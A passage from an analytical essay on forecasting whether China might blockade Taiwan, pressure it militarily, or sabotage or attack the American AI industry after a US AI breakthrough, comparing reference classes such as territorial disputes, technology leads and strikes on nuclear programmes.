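The old wars are most relevant to Taiwan, because a crisis there would involve both disputed territory and the supply of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. China could slow the American AI industry without attacking American territory by blockading the island or by holding military exercises that frighten shipping away. American export controls already prevent Chinese companies from buying the best of these chips, so China would lose less AI computing power than the United States would. But Chinese factories would lose the many ordinary chips they buy from Taiwan.

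A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave the United States with those already in its data centres. If Beijing imposed one after an American breakthrough, it would mainly limit how widely the Americans could use the system and how soon they could train the next one. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. As it makes more there, a blockade will hurt the United States less, which gives Beijing some reason to impose one sooner.

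An American lead in AI could also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon thinks AI could help whoever exploits it first to seize or hold territory, mainly through better targeting, and he guesses that it will favour defenders. If he is right, an American breakthrough could convince Chinese leaders that they would soon have no chance of taking the island by force. Fravel's theory is about this kind of decline in bargaining power, so the evidence from territorial disputes applies almost directly here.

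China responded to earlier setbacks over Taiwan with shelling and missile tests, so an AI breakthrough by a rival would not necessarily lead it to invade. Beijing might apply more pressure of that kind, but it is hard to see how this would persuade American companies to stop improving their models, and it might strengthen the American commitment to Taiwan.

Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might still strike the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. Forecasters should count these attacks separately, because fear of AI would not have caused the war.

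### How the reference class changes the forecast

The forecast depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster treats as similar. This table shows what three possible reference classes offer for three different forecasts.

| Reference class | Open attack on the United States | Sabotage of American AI | Force around Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's territorial disputes | China used force in 6 of 23, never mainly against the United States | Little guidance | Taiwan accounts for 5 of 16 uses of force |
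| American technology leads | None in 8 cases | No known case, but successful secret sabotage would not appear | 1 in 8 (Jinmen in 1958), with several causes |
| Nuclear programmes | States attacked sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons | Saboteurs repeatedly hit Iran's programme | Little guidance |

The territorial disputes give a 26% rate for an open attack, but that is the share of disputes in which China ever used force over more than half a century, and most of its opponents were far weaker than the United States. The technology cases are closer in subject, and China made no open attack in any of the eight. A simple rule for short records is to add one imaginary attack and one imaginary case without an attack, which gives a rate of one in ten. That is probably too high for missiles on American soil, since the same eight cases would also give 10% for a much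 milder act that China had never committed.

Attacks on nuclear programmes show that governments sometimes use force to stop another country from developing a technology. But the well-known cases are a biased sample, because programmes that nobody attacked get less attention. In the most relevant cases, Washington and Moscow each decided against striking the nuclear programme of a much weaker China.

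The nuclear cases are more useful for judging the risk of sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. These operations went on for years before Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. They suggest that governments are much more willing to sabotage a rival's programme than to attack it openly. But Iran could not threaten its attackers with nuclear weapons, so China should be less likely to sabotage an American programme. The territorial disputes are nearly useless for judging this risk, and a forecaster who relied on them would probably overlook sabotage, even though it is more likely than an open attack.

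For Taiwan, the estimate depends as much on the period counted as on the class of cases. China used force there five times between 1950 and 2005, by Fravel's count. If such events came at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any five years would be about 36%. But four of the five began before 1959. From 1959 to 2025, the only case is the missile tests of 1995–96, which gives a five-year chance of about 7%. Counting the 2022 exercises as a second case doubles that to about 14%. These estimates are for any use of force, not specifically an invasion, and they leave out the effect of an American AI breakthrough, which could raise the chance if Beijing thought it was losing Taiwan for good.

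A single probability that China will "use force" over AI would combine very different actions. Most of it would come from missile tests or a partial blockade near Taiwan, but many readers would interpret the figure as the chance of an attack on a data centre in Virginia.
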